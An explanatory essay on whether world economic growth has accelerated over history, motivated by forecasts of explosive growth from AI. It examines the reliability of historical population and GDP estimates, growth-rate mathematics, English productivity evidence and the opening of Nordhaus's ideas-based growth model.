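# Has long-run economic growth accelerated? The historical evidence, the ideas-based explanation, and the case for extrapolating it

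## What it means for growth to accelerate

Economic growth is the rise over time in the goods and services that people produce. Economists measure a country's output by its gross domestic product (GDP), adjusted for inflation, and world output is the sum of all countries' GDP. World output has clearly risen, but it is harder to tell whether its growth *rate* has risen too, and in what pattern, because the two best-known records seem to conflict. Estimates by the economist Angus Maddison and others suggest that world output grew very slowly for millennia and much faster after about 1800. Output per person in the United States, by contrast, has grown at about 2 percent a year since 1870, with no lasting change in that rate.

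Forecasts about AI depend a good deal on which growth record one extends. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), a report for the funder then called Open Philanthropy, finds that extending the American record to 2100 gives more decades of growth at about 2 percent a year, while extending the long world record gives 30 percent a year within a few decades. Davidson put some weight on both. He relied more on the American record for the near future, since its data are newer and better, and gave the long record more weight the further ahead he looked.

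*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) contrasts two views of AI's effect on growth. Economists such as Daron Acemoglu expect AI to add less than 2 percent to American GDP over ten years, while others think world output could grow by more than 30 percent every year. Ten years at 30 percent would multiply output almost fourteenfold. A history of acceleration would remove one objection to the high forecast, that growth rates do not change that much, but it would not show that the forecast is right.

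### Growth rates, doubling times and logarithmic scales

A growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity rises in a year. If the percentage stays the same, the growth is exponential, and the quantity doubles at regular intervals. For small rates, dividing 70 by the percentage gives the doubling time in years, so a quantity doubles in 35 years at 2 percent and in 700 years at 0.1 percent. The world economy has grown by about 3 percent a year since 1900, and *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021) gives its doubling time as 20 to 30 years. At 30 percent a year, it would double every two or three years.

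Exponential growth is easy to mistake for acceleration. A quantity that grows by exactly 2 percent a year for 300 years ends about 380 times as large as it began. On a chart with a linear vertical scale, the first 150 years lie in roughly the bottom twentieth, and the last 35 years take up half the height. The line looks flat and then seems to take off, although the growth rate never changed. Any other 300 years of the same series would give the same picture, with the bend in the same place. The "hockey stick" chart of world output therefore does not, by itself, show that growth has accelerated.

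A logarithmic scale distinguishes accelerating growth from growth at a constant rate. Equal distances on it represent equal multiplications, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Growth at a constant rate appears as a straight line, steeper for a higher rate, and a rising rate appears as an upward curve. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette plotted estimated world population this way from the year 0 to 1970 and found a strong upward curve. They also found one in estimated world GDP. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) drew the best straight line through a series for world output that starts in 10,000 BCE, and it fitted poorly.

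If the estimates are roughly right, growth at a constant exponential rate does not describe the whole record. But an upward curve on a log scale shows only that the growth rate rose at some point, which could have been a single jump between two periods of steady growth.

### Three quantities that can accelerate

World output is world population multiplied by output per person, and its growth rate is therefore roughly the sum of two others:

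growth of world output ≈ growth of population + growth of output per person

With population growing at 1 percent and output per person at 2 percent, world output grows at 3.02 percent. At ordinary growth rates, the extra 0.02 percentage points above the sum of the two rates are too small to matter.

Population and output per person can each accelerate without the other. Until about 1800, as Roodman notes, most people lived barely above subsistence, so world output grew mostly because population did. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) claims that world GDP would have accelerated between the years 1 and 1973 through population growth alone, even if surplus output per person had stayed constant. In its model, surplus per person actually rises in proportion to population, so both grow at the same rate and total surplus grows twice as fast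 as population.

Population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by about half. Growth in total output has slowed less, partly because China and other historically poor countries have been catching up with rich ones.

A third quantity to track is output per person at the frontier, the group of countries with the highest productivity. Economists usually use the United States to represent it. Poor countries can grow quickly by adopting machines and methods that already exist elsewhere, but growth at the frontier must come from new ideas. Catch-up can therefore accelerate world output per person for decades while the frontier grows at its old pace, but this kind of acceleration runs out as the gap closes. According to Davidson, this is why many economists forecast world output in three pieces: frontier growth, catch-up growth and population growth.

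This partly reconciles the two records, since one covers total output over thousands of years and the other covers frontier output per person over 150. But frontier growth must have been much slower than 2 percent a year at some earlier time. Five centuries of growth at that rate would multiply income about 20,000 times. To reach the present American level, people in the 1520s would have started with a few dollars a year, far below Maddison's figure of $400 for bare subsistence (in 1990 prices). It is still unclear when frontier growth sped up, how suddenly, and whether it can do so again.

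### Three shapes of a growth record

In the simplest case, the economy grows at one constant rate throughout. The rate could also jump a few times between constant values, for example from 0.1 percent a year for many centuries to 2 percent afterwards. On a logarithmic scale, output would then follow straight segments with a kink at each jump. Or the rate may rise with the size of the economy, so that the economy grows by a larger percentage when it is large than it did when it was small.

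These shapes lead to different forecasts even where they fit the past about equally well. If the growth rate is constant, growth continues at that rate. If the rate has jumped a few times, the latest rate continues until the next jump, and the few past jumps give little basis for predicting when that will come. If the rate rises with the level of output, growth keeps accelerating without any new cause, because each increase in output raises the rate further.

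A short equation covers both the constant rate and the rate that rises with the level:

g = s·Y^B

Here g is the growth rate, Y is the level of output (or population), and s is a constant that scales the growth rate. The exponent B determines how strongly the growth rate depends on the level. With B = 0, g always equals s and growth is exponential. With B = 1, the growth rate is proportional to the level, so doubling output doubles the rate. With B = ½, output has to quadruple before the rate doubles. If B is negative, growth slows as the economy gets larger. Roodman fitted a version of this equation, with random shocks added, to estimates of world output over twelve thousand years.

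Suppose that B = 1 and that output starts at 1, growing at 1 percent a year. At a constant 1 percent, output would take about 70 years to double. Because the growth rate rises with output, the first doubling takes only 50 years, and growth is then 2 percent a year. At twice the growth rate, the next doubling takes half as long, 25 years. The one after that takes 12½ years, then 6¼, and so on. These intervals add up to 100 years, so the formula implies infinitely many doublings within a century. After 90 years output is 10 and growth is 10 percent a year, and at year 100 both are infinite.

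The table compares this path with two others that start from the same level and the same 1 percent, with growth compounding continuously.

| Year | B = 0: output (growth rate) | B = ½: output (growth rate) | B = 1: output (growth rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 (1%) | 1.00 (1%) | 1 (1%) |
| 50 | 1.65 (1%) | 1.78 (1.3%) | 2 (2%) |
| 75 | 2.12 (1%) | 2.56 (1.6%) | 4 (4%) |
| 90 | 2.46 (1%) | 3.31 (1.8%) | 10 (10%) |
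| 99 | 2.69 (1%) | 3.92 (2.0%) | 100 (100%) |

After 50 years, the three levels are still within about 20 percent of one another. It would be hard to tell the curves apart at that stage using rough estimates of output, even though one of them reaches infinity 50 years later.

If B is ½, the formula still reaches infinity, but later, in year 200. In general, it reaches infinity after 1/(B × g) years, where g is the starting growth rate written as a decimal. Every B above 0 gives a finite date because each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, and intervals that shrink this way have a finite sum. This is called hyperbolic growth.

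Hyperbolic growth is a special case of superexponential growth, which is any growth whose percentage rate rises over time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) shows that some superexponential paths never reach infinity. If the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of the level, successive doublings take times roughly in the ratio 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. The sum of these times has no limit, so the level stays finite at every date. In a simpler example from the paper, a quantity grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. If the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, growth accelerates forever, but the quantity also stays finite at every date. Rising growth rates therefore do not establish that growth is hyperbolic, or that the level would become infinite at a particular date.

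Output cannot be infinite, so the formula must fail before any such date. Ord is not sure that anyone working on these models expects otherwise. Roodman compares the infinities to the breakdown of classical physics near the speed of light, where effects that are negligible at low speeds become important. In the growth equation, one such neglected effect may be delay. The equation treats each improvement as spreading through the economy at once, but real inventions take time to adopt. With a fixed minimum delay, the quantities can become enormous but never infinite.

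How much output grows depends heavily on when the formula fails. In the B = 1 example, output reaches 20 times its starting level if the formula fails at year 95, and 100 times if it fails at year 99. The formula can also fail much earlier. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve of this type to world population since the birth of Jesus and dated the infinity, evidently as a joke, to Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow 58 years before that date. Roodman's fit to world output reaches infinity around 2047. Infinite output is impossible, but that does not settle how much of the growth before that point could happen.

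### Explosive growth and intelligence explosions

In this debate, "explosive growth" usually means world output growing at about 30 percent a year or more, roughly ten times the present rate. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use a stricter test, which requires a year's world output to exceed 130 percent of the highest level in any earlier year. If output fell by 40 percent in a disaster and then grew by 35 percent, it would pass the simple test but fail theirs, since it would still be below its old peak. The 30 percent threshold is a convention, and it concerns only the speed of growth. An economy growing at a steady 30 percent would meet it even though its growth was exponential. In the B = 1 example, growth is hyperbolic from the first year but does not pass 30 percent until about year 97.

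An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems improving AI systems. The phrase comes from I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all intellectual activities could design a still better machine, which could do the same, and so on. An intelligence explosion is measured by what AI systems can do, not by GDP. Researchers at METR, an AI evaluation group, study the process to forecast capabilities, which they need to do to judge risk (*Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026).

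A tenfold gain in capability need not mean a tenfold gain in output, though people sometimes treat an explosion in one as an explosion in the other. The confusion arises partly because capability has no natural unit. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating, the standard scale of playing strength. But Elo is a logarithmic scale of the odds of winning, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds against a fixed opponent. GDP growth depends much less, if at all, on such a choice of scale.

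Even with an agreed unit, output depends on many things besides the one that improved. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, yet nobody has become 100 million times more productive. A computer inverts a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) considers what would happen if AI made all software free. The gain would be real but limited, because software accounts for about 2 percent of the American economy, and energy and physical goods would stay scarce.

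Economic growth can also accelerate without further technological progress. Erdil and Besiroglu describe an economy in which AI systems match human workers and technology then stops improving. If each system is cheap enough to run, investment increases the number of systems so fast that output grows by more than 30 percent a year.

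## The historical estimates of population and output, and what they show

For most of history, nobody measured the world's population or output. Modern censuses began in the late eighteenth century and spread in the nineteenth, and official GDP statistics came later still. Any earlier figure for the whole world is a reconstruction, made by extending a few scattered records with assumptions, some of them about growth itself. If a scholar assumes that population rose along a smooth, accelerating curve, the resulting series will accelerate, but it won't be evidence that growth actually did.

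### How scholars estimate past population

Most long-run studies take their population figures, directly or at second hand, from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for general readers. The book gives populations for most modern countries at intervals of a century or half-century, in some cases back to 400 BCE, but seldom explains how they arrived at the figures. Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, inferred their methods from their remarks and from patterns in the figures.

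The most reliable method starts from a country's first census and works backwards, subtracting births and adding back deaths and emigrants. E. A. Wrigley and Roger Schofield did this for England from the 1841 census back to 1541. Few other places have the records to do this. McEvedy and Jones gave population figures for Burma covering more than two thousand years, though they knew of only one count of houses, from 1783, and colonial censuses from 1871 on.

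Where the records ran out, they relied on general beliefs about growth. They apparently assumed that population grew at a constant rate until the late Middle Ages, and they gave the same rate to countries they thought were alike. Their estimates show exactly the same growth between the years 1 and 1000 for 35 percent of countries. They also estimated how many people a given kind of economy could feed and used that number as the population. They were open about all this and admitted that they had pulled figures out of the sky, though "not often."

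Researchers usually estimate the population before farming by multiplying the area people inhabited by the population density of modern hunter-gatherers. McEvedy and Jones used this method, as did the ecologist Edward Deevey in 1960. At 0.1 people per square kilometre, for example, 40 million square kilometres of inhabited land would hold 4 million people, which is a common estimate for 10,000 BCE.

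Dow and Reed (2008) point out in *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* that this method produces slow growth even without technological progress. The assumed density stays fixed, so the estimate rises whenever people settle a new continent, even if their tools and skills have not changed and they simply crossed a land bridge opened by a change in climate. Evidence of technological progress would be a rise in density within one region whose natural resources stayed the same. Archaeologists who tracked populations in several regions, including western Europe, Peru, Australia and Tasmania, mostly found that they stayed level for thousands of years or rose and fell with the climate. Dow and Reed conclude that growth rates before farming typically centred on zero.

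Other series of world population agree closely, but their agreement is weak support because they borrow from one another. Newberry traced the borrowing in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*. The economist Michael Kremer's 1993 series, which is widely used by growth economists, takes most of its figures from McEvedy and Jones, adds United Nations figures from 1920 on, and uses several of Deevey's figures for the time before 10,000 BCE. HYDE, a database of past population and land use, is almost identical to the atlas except for recent decades. McEvedy and Jones themselves relied on work from decades earlier, and Newberry found few if any independent sets of estimates.

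### How economists estimate past output

Output is harder to reconstruct than population because it requires both quantities of goods and prices to value them. Angus Maddison's estimates for the years since 1820 are in "1990 international dollars". He converted each currency at the rate that keeps its purchasing power the same, and valued goods at the prices of a country in the middle of the world income distribution. This gives how rich each country was relative to the others in one benchmark year. He then worked backward from that year using estimates of each country's growth, so an error in the benchmark affects every earlier year too.

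For the distant past, Maddison gave figures only for widely spaced years: 1, 1000, 1500 and a few later dates. A growth rate between two such dates is an average, so the rate for 1000 to 1500 would be the same even if all the growth had happened after 1450.

For the years before 1820, he had to rely heavily on assumptions. In his 1995 estimates, output per person between 1500 and 1820 did not grow in Asia and Africa, grew by 0.1 percent a year in Latin America and eastern Europe, and grew by 0.2 percent a year in western Europe, a rate he took from the economist Simon Kuznets. Over those 320 years, the 0.2 percent assumption alone raises western European output per person by about 90 percent.

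Maddison later estimated output per person in the Roman Empire in 14 CE. *The World Economy in very long view* (2012), a blog post on his book *Contours of the World Economy*, gives his figures as $400 in Britain, $473 in France and $809 in Italy, which was richer because of booty. The British figure equals his allowance for bare subsistence. No province could fall below that level, so where evidence is thin, an estimate of $400 may reflect only the belief that people were poor.

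Colleagues of Maddison's set up the Maddison Project in March 2010 to continue his work (Bolt and Zanden, 2014, *The Maddison Project*). Its latest release, the *Maddison Project Database 2023* (Groningen Growth and Development Centre), covers 169 countries up to 2022 and includes new estimates for 13 countries that reach back centuries before the Industrial Revolution. According to *The Maddison Project* (Groningen Growth and Development Centre, 2024), there were pockets of growth before 1820, but the world economy began to accelerate only after that year. This is a broad claim to base on so few countries, and the project's regional estimates start only in 1820 (Our World in Data, 2025). *Global average GDP per capita over the long run* (Our World in Data, 2025) combines the project's figures with Maddison's older database and recent World Bank data to give a world average that begins in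 the year 1.

Researchers are still discussing which benchmark to use. Bolt and van Zanden (2025), in *Maddison‐style estimates of the evolution of the world economy*, compare the 1990 benchmark with one from 2011 and with a method that combines several benchmarks. In a chapter for the OECD, Bolt and others tested such approaches and found that Maddison's 1990 benchmark still gives the most plausible results.

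The boldest series, in the economist Brad De Long's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998), starts a million years ago. De Long plotted Maddison's world output per person against the growth rate of world population from the early nineteenth century to the Second World War. The two rose together, with each extra percentage point of population growth associated with about $1,165 more output per person. The fit was close, but the statistics De Long reports imply only about eleven data points.

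De Long then used this relationship to estimate income from population growth. If people in poor societies have more surviving children when they have more to live on, faster population growth indicates an income further above subsistence. Population growth of 0.1 percent a year would mean an income about $117 higher than with no growth. De Long applied this to Kremer's population series to estimate income for every date. He also gave an alternative series in which output per person stays flat before 1500.

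De Long's preferred figures also include a large adjustment for new kinds of goods. Maddison valued past output at recent prices and did not account for how few kinds of goods people could buy. De Long estimated that three-quarters of present spending goes on things that did not exist in 1800. In some growth models, real output is proportional to purchasing power times the number of kinds of goods, so he multiplied total growth since 1800 by four, a step he called somewhat arbitrary. This adds about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth over the last two centuries. He made no such adjustment for earlier centuries, in effect assuming that the number of kinds of goods was constant until 1800. Part of the acceleration in his preferred series therefore comes from an assumption about when new goods appeared.

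### Growth rates since the year 1

The table below uses De Long's figures without the adjustment for new goods. Output per person is essentially Maddison's from 1820 to the early 1990s, though De Long's dates differ from Maddison's by a few years. De Long inferred the figures before 1820 from population. Each growth rate is the yearly average since the date in the row above, and dollars are international dollars at 1990 prices.

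| Year | Population (millions) | Growth | Output per person | Growth | World output (billions) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170 | | $404 | | $69 | |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.04% | $494 | 0.02% | $131 | 0.06% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.09% | $512 | 0.01% | $218 | 0.10% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.25% | $722 | 0.11% | $650 | 0.37% |
| 1875 | 1,325 | 0.52% | $948 | 0.36% | $1,256 | 0.88% |
| 1920 | 1,813 | 0.70% | $1,550 | 1.10% | $2,810 | 1.81% |
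| 1950 | 2,516 | 1.10% | $2,138 | 1.08% | $5,379 | 2.19% |
| 1975 | 4,079 | 1.95% | $4,119 | 2.66% | $16,801 | 4.66% |
| 2000 | 6,272 | 1.74% | $6,103 | 1.59% | $38,282 | 3.35% |

World output grew faster in each interval than in the one before, except the last. Until 1800, most of the growth came from population, which accounted for roughly 70 percent of it in the first millennium and more than 90 percent between 1000 and 1500. If output per person was flat before 1500, as in De Long's alternative series, population accounted for all the growth up to that date. Output per person became the larger source of growth between 1875 and 1920. The two contributed about equally from 1920 to 1950, and both then grew faster.

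World output growth peaked in the third quarter of the twentieth century. De Long's estimates, taken at five-year intervals, show growth of about 5 percent a year in the early 1950s and again through the 1960s. After 1975, population and output per person both grew more slowly. World output more than doubled between 1975 and 2000, but its growth rate fell by more than a percentage point. Any formula in which the growth rate rises with the level of output would predict an increase over that period.

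More recent figures use different prices, so one cannot simply add them as another row. RNA News' *Growth of global GDP per capita has been remarkably steady* describes a chart in which world output per person rises from just above $11,000 in 1994 to around $21,000 in 2024, at 2021 prices. This is growth of a little over 2 percent a year. Since population now grows by about 1 percent a year, total output has been growing by a little over 3 percent, well below the peak rate.

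### Acceleration as a "stylised fact"

Growth economists have mostly accepted the acceleration as something their models should explain. In 1961 Nicholas Kaldor listed six "stylised facts", broad regularities found in studies of twentieth-century growth, such as that output per worker grew at a sustained rate. In *The New Kaldor Facts*, Jones and Romer (2010) drew up a new list, and its second entry is accelerating growth. Over thousands of years, the growth of both population and output per person rose from practically zero to the rates of the last century.

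Their chart runs from the year 1 to the present on a logarithmic scale, and both lines curve upwards. It covers what they call "the West" (the United States and twelve western European countries), using data from Maddison. Because these countries later became rich, a sample limited to them will tend to show more acceleration than the world as a whole.

In *The Facts of Economic Growth*, Jones (2015) gives growth rates for the West in a table labeled as world growth, and adds that Maddison's world figures show a similar pattern. Output per person fell by 0.03 percent a year from 1 to 1000. It then grew by 0.12 percent a year to 1500, by 0.15 percent to 1820, by 1.24 percent to 1900 and by 1.94 percent to 2006. More than half of the acceleration came with the start of the nineteenth-century period, and most of the rest with the start of the twentieth. The rise from 0.12 to 0.15 percent is far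 too small to be meaningful, given that Maddison at one stage assumed a rate of 0.2 percent for western Europe after 1500. Population growth in the same countries rose from 0.01 percent a year in the first millennium to 1.01 percent in the nineteenth century, then fell to 0.76 percent.

The accompanying chart has a linear scale, on which even constant exponential growth looks like a hockey stick, so its shape is not evidence of acceleration. An earlier chart by Jones, from 2005, assumes zero growth in output per person before 1500, so its line is flat for the first fifteen centuries by assumption.

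Jones and Romer also cite William Nordhaus's estimates of the price of artificial light over forty thousand years, which do not depend on estimates of population or GDP. Between 38,000 and 1750 BCE the price fell by about 17 percent, as people switched from animal or vegetable fat to sesame oil. By the early 1800s candles and whale oil had lowered it by a further 87 percent, or 0.06 percent a year. It then fell by 2.3 percent a year in the nineteenth century and 6.3 percent a year in the twentieth. Light is a single good, and technology has transformed it more than most, so these rates overstate progress in general. But the change after 1800 is so large that it is hard to attribute to bad data.

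### Whether the population figures can bear the weight

Guinnane's most damaging finding for tests of acceleration is how McEvedy and Jones justified their estimate of world population in the year 1, which is about 100 million below their figure for the year 1000. They defended it against an earlier author on the ground that it fitted better on the "exponentially rising curve" that everyone agreed described population growth. John Caldwell and Thomas Schindlmayr called this a dangerous circularity, and the French demographer Jean-Noël Biraben dismissed the data because of it. Raising the estimate for the year 1 from 170 million to 250 million lowers growth over the next thousand years from 0.04 percent a year to less than 0.01 percent.

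Many of the national figures also look contrived. In the atlas, England gains 750,000 people between 1600 and 1650 and another 750,000 by 1700. Austria gains 250,000 every fifty years from 1650 to 1800, and Thailand gains 250,000 in the sixteenth century and again in the seventeenth.

Maddison used research published since 1978 to correct some of the figures in McEvedy and Jones's atlas, but he changed only 23 percent of those for the year 1000 and 40 percent of those for 1500. For many countries, his database reproduces the atlas's figures for years before 1500.

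Guinnane mainly criticizes economists who compare countries with one another. World totals should be more reliable in one respect, because independent errors can offset each other when one country's figure is too high and another's is too low. But errors do not cancel when they come from an assumption the compilers applied everywhere, such as constant growth before the late Middle Ages, and this is the type of error that would mislead a study of long-run growth.

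De Long remarked that the various estimates of world population are close together, but that this does not mean they are correct, "just that they are the same". For 5000 BCE, however, one author's estimate is about eight times the others.

Some independent evidence supports a step up in growth when farming began. Newberry cites a 2011 genetic study by Christopher Gignoux, Brenna Henn and Joanna Mountain, which found that population grew about five times as fast after the invention of agriculture as in earlier expansions of hunter-gatherers. Archaeologists have also found signs of a sharp rise in birth rates at that time, though deaths may have risen too. This evidence doesn't show whether growth kept rising over the thousands of years that followed.

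### The dispute over incomes before 1820

The economic historian Gregory Clark has been the sharpest critic of Maddison's early income figures. In *A. Maddison*, a review of *Contours of the World Economy*, Clark considers criticism of the estimates after 1800 to be expected for such an ambitious project, but he objects to extending the estimates into the pre-industrial past.

Maddison's figures have western incomes roughly doubling between the years 1 and 1820. Clark's book *A Farewell to Alms* rejects such figures on theoretical grounds, as inconsistent with the logic of a Malthusian economy. In such an economy, higher income leads to more people, and more people on the same land push income back down. Better technology therefore ends up supporting a larger population at about the old standard of living.

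Persson, in *The Malthus delusion*, replied that Maddison had made a painstaking effort to find evidence on incomes, and that Clark dismissed it because it contradicted his theory. Persson has a point, since a theory cannot by itself show that a measurement is wrong. But his reply is weaker where Maddison's early figures rest on assumptions, such as a growth rate borrowed from Kuznets and a floor of $400. Clark was entitled to counter those with an assumption of his own.

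The disagreement is largely about how quickly population responds to income. If it responds within a generation or two, income cannot stay above its old level for long, and Clark's argument is strong. If the response takes centuries, incomes can drift upwards for a long time even in a Malthusian economy.

Clark's criticism mostly bears on how abruptly growth accelerated, not on whether it did. If incomes were flat before 1800, the rise afterwards is more abrupt.

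### Testing growth laws on De Long's series

De Long's series is tempting for anyone who wants to know whether growth rises with the size of the economy, because it is so long. But before 1820 it contains no information about output beyond what is already in the population figures. In Kremer's data, population grew, up to 1950, at a rate roughly proportional to its level. De Long made income per person depend on the growth rate of population. Put together, these two relationships make income rise with the number of people:

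output per person ≈ floor + c × population

Here c is a constant. World output is population times output per person, so it contains a term in population squared and accelerates even more than population does. A finding that output grew faster as it got larger therefore just repeats the pattern in Kremer's population series, amplified by De Long's formula.

De Long's estimate of output per person falls by a third, from $494 in the year 1000 to $331 in 1300. No historian measured this fall. It comes from the formula, which implies that people had hardly anything to spare when population was not growing, and Kremer's estimate of world population is 360 million in 1200, 1250 and 1300.

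His alternative series has the same problem. It fixes output per person before 1500, so world output is population multiplied by a constant, and testing one also tests the other. Both versions rely on a single series for the world before 1500, and McEvedy and Jones drew parts of it to fit a curve. They also inferred some populations from their view of what the economy could support. In those cases, the output estimates come from population estimates that were themselves based on assumptions about the economy.

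Newberry knows how De Long made the series and still prefers the version without the new-goods adjustment to any other for world output per person. Using it as a rough guide to levels may be reasonable, since incomes near subsistence cannot have varied enormously. Problems arise when someone fits a curve to the series and treats each row as a separate observation.

### What the English records show

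England has much better records than the world as a whole. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, used them to estimate England's productivity from 1250 to 1870, meaning how much output its economy got from given amounts of land, labour and capital. Nobody recorded productivity at the time, so they inferred it from wages and population, which are among the best-measured series for such a long period.

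The idea is that land was fixed, so an extra worker added less when there were already many workers, and wages were lower when population was higher. In its simplest form, the relationship is

log wage = constant + log productivity − d × log population

where d measures how strongly a larger population depresses wages. If d were ½, halving the population would raise wages by 41 percent with no change in productivity. Once d is known, any change in wages that population cannot account for must come from productivity.

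Bouscasse and colleagues estimated d in two ways and got similar results. The first compares wages and population before and after the Black Death, which killed people for reasons unrelated to the economy. The second uses a full model in which population also responds to wages.

The pattern is visible even without the statistics. Between 1300 and 1450, plague cut the English population by half, and real wages rose substantially. Then the population recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both had returned almost exactly to their 1300 levels. If productivity had grown in those three centuries, the same number of people would have earned more. During the seventeenth century, wages and population began to rise together.

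In the full estimates, productivity growth was zero from 1250 to 1590, about 0.2 percent a year from 1600 to 1800, and about 0.5 percent a year from 1810 to 1860. Productivity in 1850 was 95 percent higher than in 1500.

Other scholars who studied England got different answers. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues found slow but steady growth in British output per person from 1270 on. In Clark's series, productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Clark commented that the swings in the series, unless they are measurement error, imply "quite inexplicable fluctuations" in the pre-industrial economy. Robert Allen estimated that productivity in farming alone rose by 162 percent between 1500 and 1850, which fits the new estimates much better. So does the finding by Patrick Wallis, Justin Colson and David Chilosi that the share of workers in agriculture began its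 long fall around 1600.

The new estimates have weak points too. They assume that employers paid workers what an extra worker added to output, which Bouscasse and colleagues admit is a strong assumption for pre-industrial England. The size of the jump in productivity after 1800 also depends on how one treats land. Steam power made production less dependent on land, and the model includes an allowance for this from the start of the Industrial Revolution, which attributes part of the rise in output to land's declining role. Without that allowance, the break in productivity around 1810 is much larger.

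The English data also don't rule out very slow growth before 1600. Kremer's population data imply a tiny growth rate for 1200 to 1500, which is within the range that Bouscasse and colleagues consider credible. The English data are precise enough to distinguish growth of 0.2 percent a year from zero, but not growth of 0.02 percent, and any early acceleration would have involved rates about that small.

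Their estimates also weaken Clark's argument from theory. They estimate that a doubling of real income raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade, and that the population took more than a century to recover half of its losses after a plague. Because population responded so slowly, a few centuries of modest productivity growth could hold wages well above their old level. Rising incomes like those Maddison reports are therefore possible in a Malthusian economy, though this doesn't show that his particular figures are right.

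The English response is also fairly close to the one De Long assumed for the world, which lends his slope some support. On his line, a rise in income from $400 to $800 adds about 0.34 percentage points a year to population growth, and the English range is about 0.3 to 0.6. But the method can fail. In England after the Black Death, population fell while wages rose, so estimating income from population growth would wrongly give low incomes for those years.

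### Constant percentages or constant increments

Everything so far has measured growth in percentages. Thomas Philippon, an economist at New York University, argues in *Additive Growth* (2022) that this is the wrong way to describe productivity because it grows by constant increments. Suppose productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points every year. Its growth rate is 2 percent at first, 1 percent after fifty years, when the level is 200, and 0.5 percent after a hundred and fifty years. On this view, a falling growth rate needs no special cause, and it would be surprising if the rate stayed constant.

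Recent American data do not settle the matter, because neither a constant percentage nor a constant increment fits them well. In Jones's breakdown of growth in output per hour, productivity contributed 3.2 percentage points a year from 1948 to 1973 and only 0.8 from 1973 to 1990. This looks like the decline Philippon's account predicts, though it is very steep. But productivity's contribution then rose to 2.3 points a year in the late 1990s, before falling to 1.1 after 2007.

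A single fixed increment clearly does not fit longer periods. If English productivity is set at 100 in 1600, the rates that Bouscasse and colleagues estimate imply a gain of 2 points in the first decade, about 3 points in the decade before 1800, and more than 7 points a decade after 1810. An additive model can fit these gains only if the increment itself jumps, so growth can be additive within each period and still accelerate from one period to the next. Philippon's claim is also about productivity alone. Total output can still grow at a steady or rising percentage rate if population and capital grow fast enough.

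### Which claims survive

No plausible error in the old figures removes the contrast between modern and pre-modern growth. Population grew by about 1.4 percent a year in the twentieth century, when most countries had censuses. If it had always grown at that rate, only two people would have been alive around the year 380. The same limit applies to world output per person as to American income. If world output per person had always grown at its average rate since 1875, about 1.5 percent a year, it would have been below Maddison's $400 shortly before 1820.

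The conclusion that population was important before 1800 is also fairly safe, because it holds whether output per person was flat, as Clark thinks, or rose slowly, as Maddison and De Long estimate. Official statistics cover the peak of world growth in the 1950s and 1960s and the slowdown since.

Population probably grew faster after 1500 than before, but the evidence for this is less secure. If growth had been constant from the year 1 to 1900, about a billion people would have been alive in 1500, more than twice the estimate of 425 million. That would be a very large error for a world total, though an error of that size is possible for a single region. Scholars' estimates of the population of North America north of Mexico before European contact still range from 1.2 to 6.1 million.

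There is good evidence from wages, farm output and the movement of workers out of agriculture that sustained productivity growth in England began around 1600. One cannot extend that date to the world as a whole, and Broadberry and colleagues would put the beginning of British growth much earlier.

The claims that the estimates cannot support are mostly about how growth changed over time. The data cannot show that growth sped up between the year 1 and 1500, because the rates differ by only a few hundredths of a percentage point and the starting figure was chosen to fit a curve. They also cannot show whether output per person rose at all in that period. Deevey's method gives no evidence of technological progress among hunter-gatherers. The most important claim for extrapolation is that the growth rate rose smoothly with the size of the world economy over many thousands of years. De Long's output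 figures do not independently support this claim, because he calculated them from population.

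## Nordhaus's 1969 model: why growth depends on population

The historical estimates show that growth was much faster after 1800 than before, but they do not explain why. The leading growth theory of the 1950s did not explain it either. Robert Solow's 1956 model assumes that technology improves at a constant rate, and in the long run output per person grows at that same rate. This matched the American record of about 2 percent a year rather well, according to *Economic Growth, Technological Change, and Climate Change* (2018), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for that year's Nobel prize in economics. But because the model assumes the rate of technical progress, it cannot explain what would change that rate.

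In the 1960s several economists, including William Nordhaus, treated technical knowledge as something that people produce. In *An Economic Theory of Technological Change* (1969), Nordhaus derived the result that the long-run growth rate of income per person is proportional to the growth rate of population. He published a book on the same subject that year, *Invention, Growth, and Welfare*.

### Why ideas give increasing returns

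Most goods are rival, meaning that one person's use limits another's. Two people cannot drive the same car to different places at the same time. Ideas are nonrival, since one person's use of an idea leaves it fully available to everyone else. Thomas Jefferson made this point in an 1813 letter, comparing an idea to a flame that can light a second candle without dimming the first.

*Growth and Ideas* (Jones 2004) uses computer chips to show what this means for production. A firm can double its output by building a second, identical factory and hiring the same number of equally skilled workers to run it. It does not have to invent the chip again, because both factories can use the same design. Doubling labour and capital therefore doubles output with no new ideas. If the firm also gets a better design, output more than doubles. In economists' terms, production has constant returns to labour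 and capital, and increasing returns to labour, capital and ideas together.

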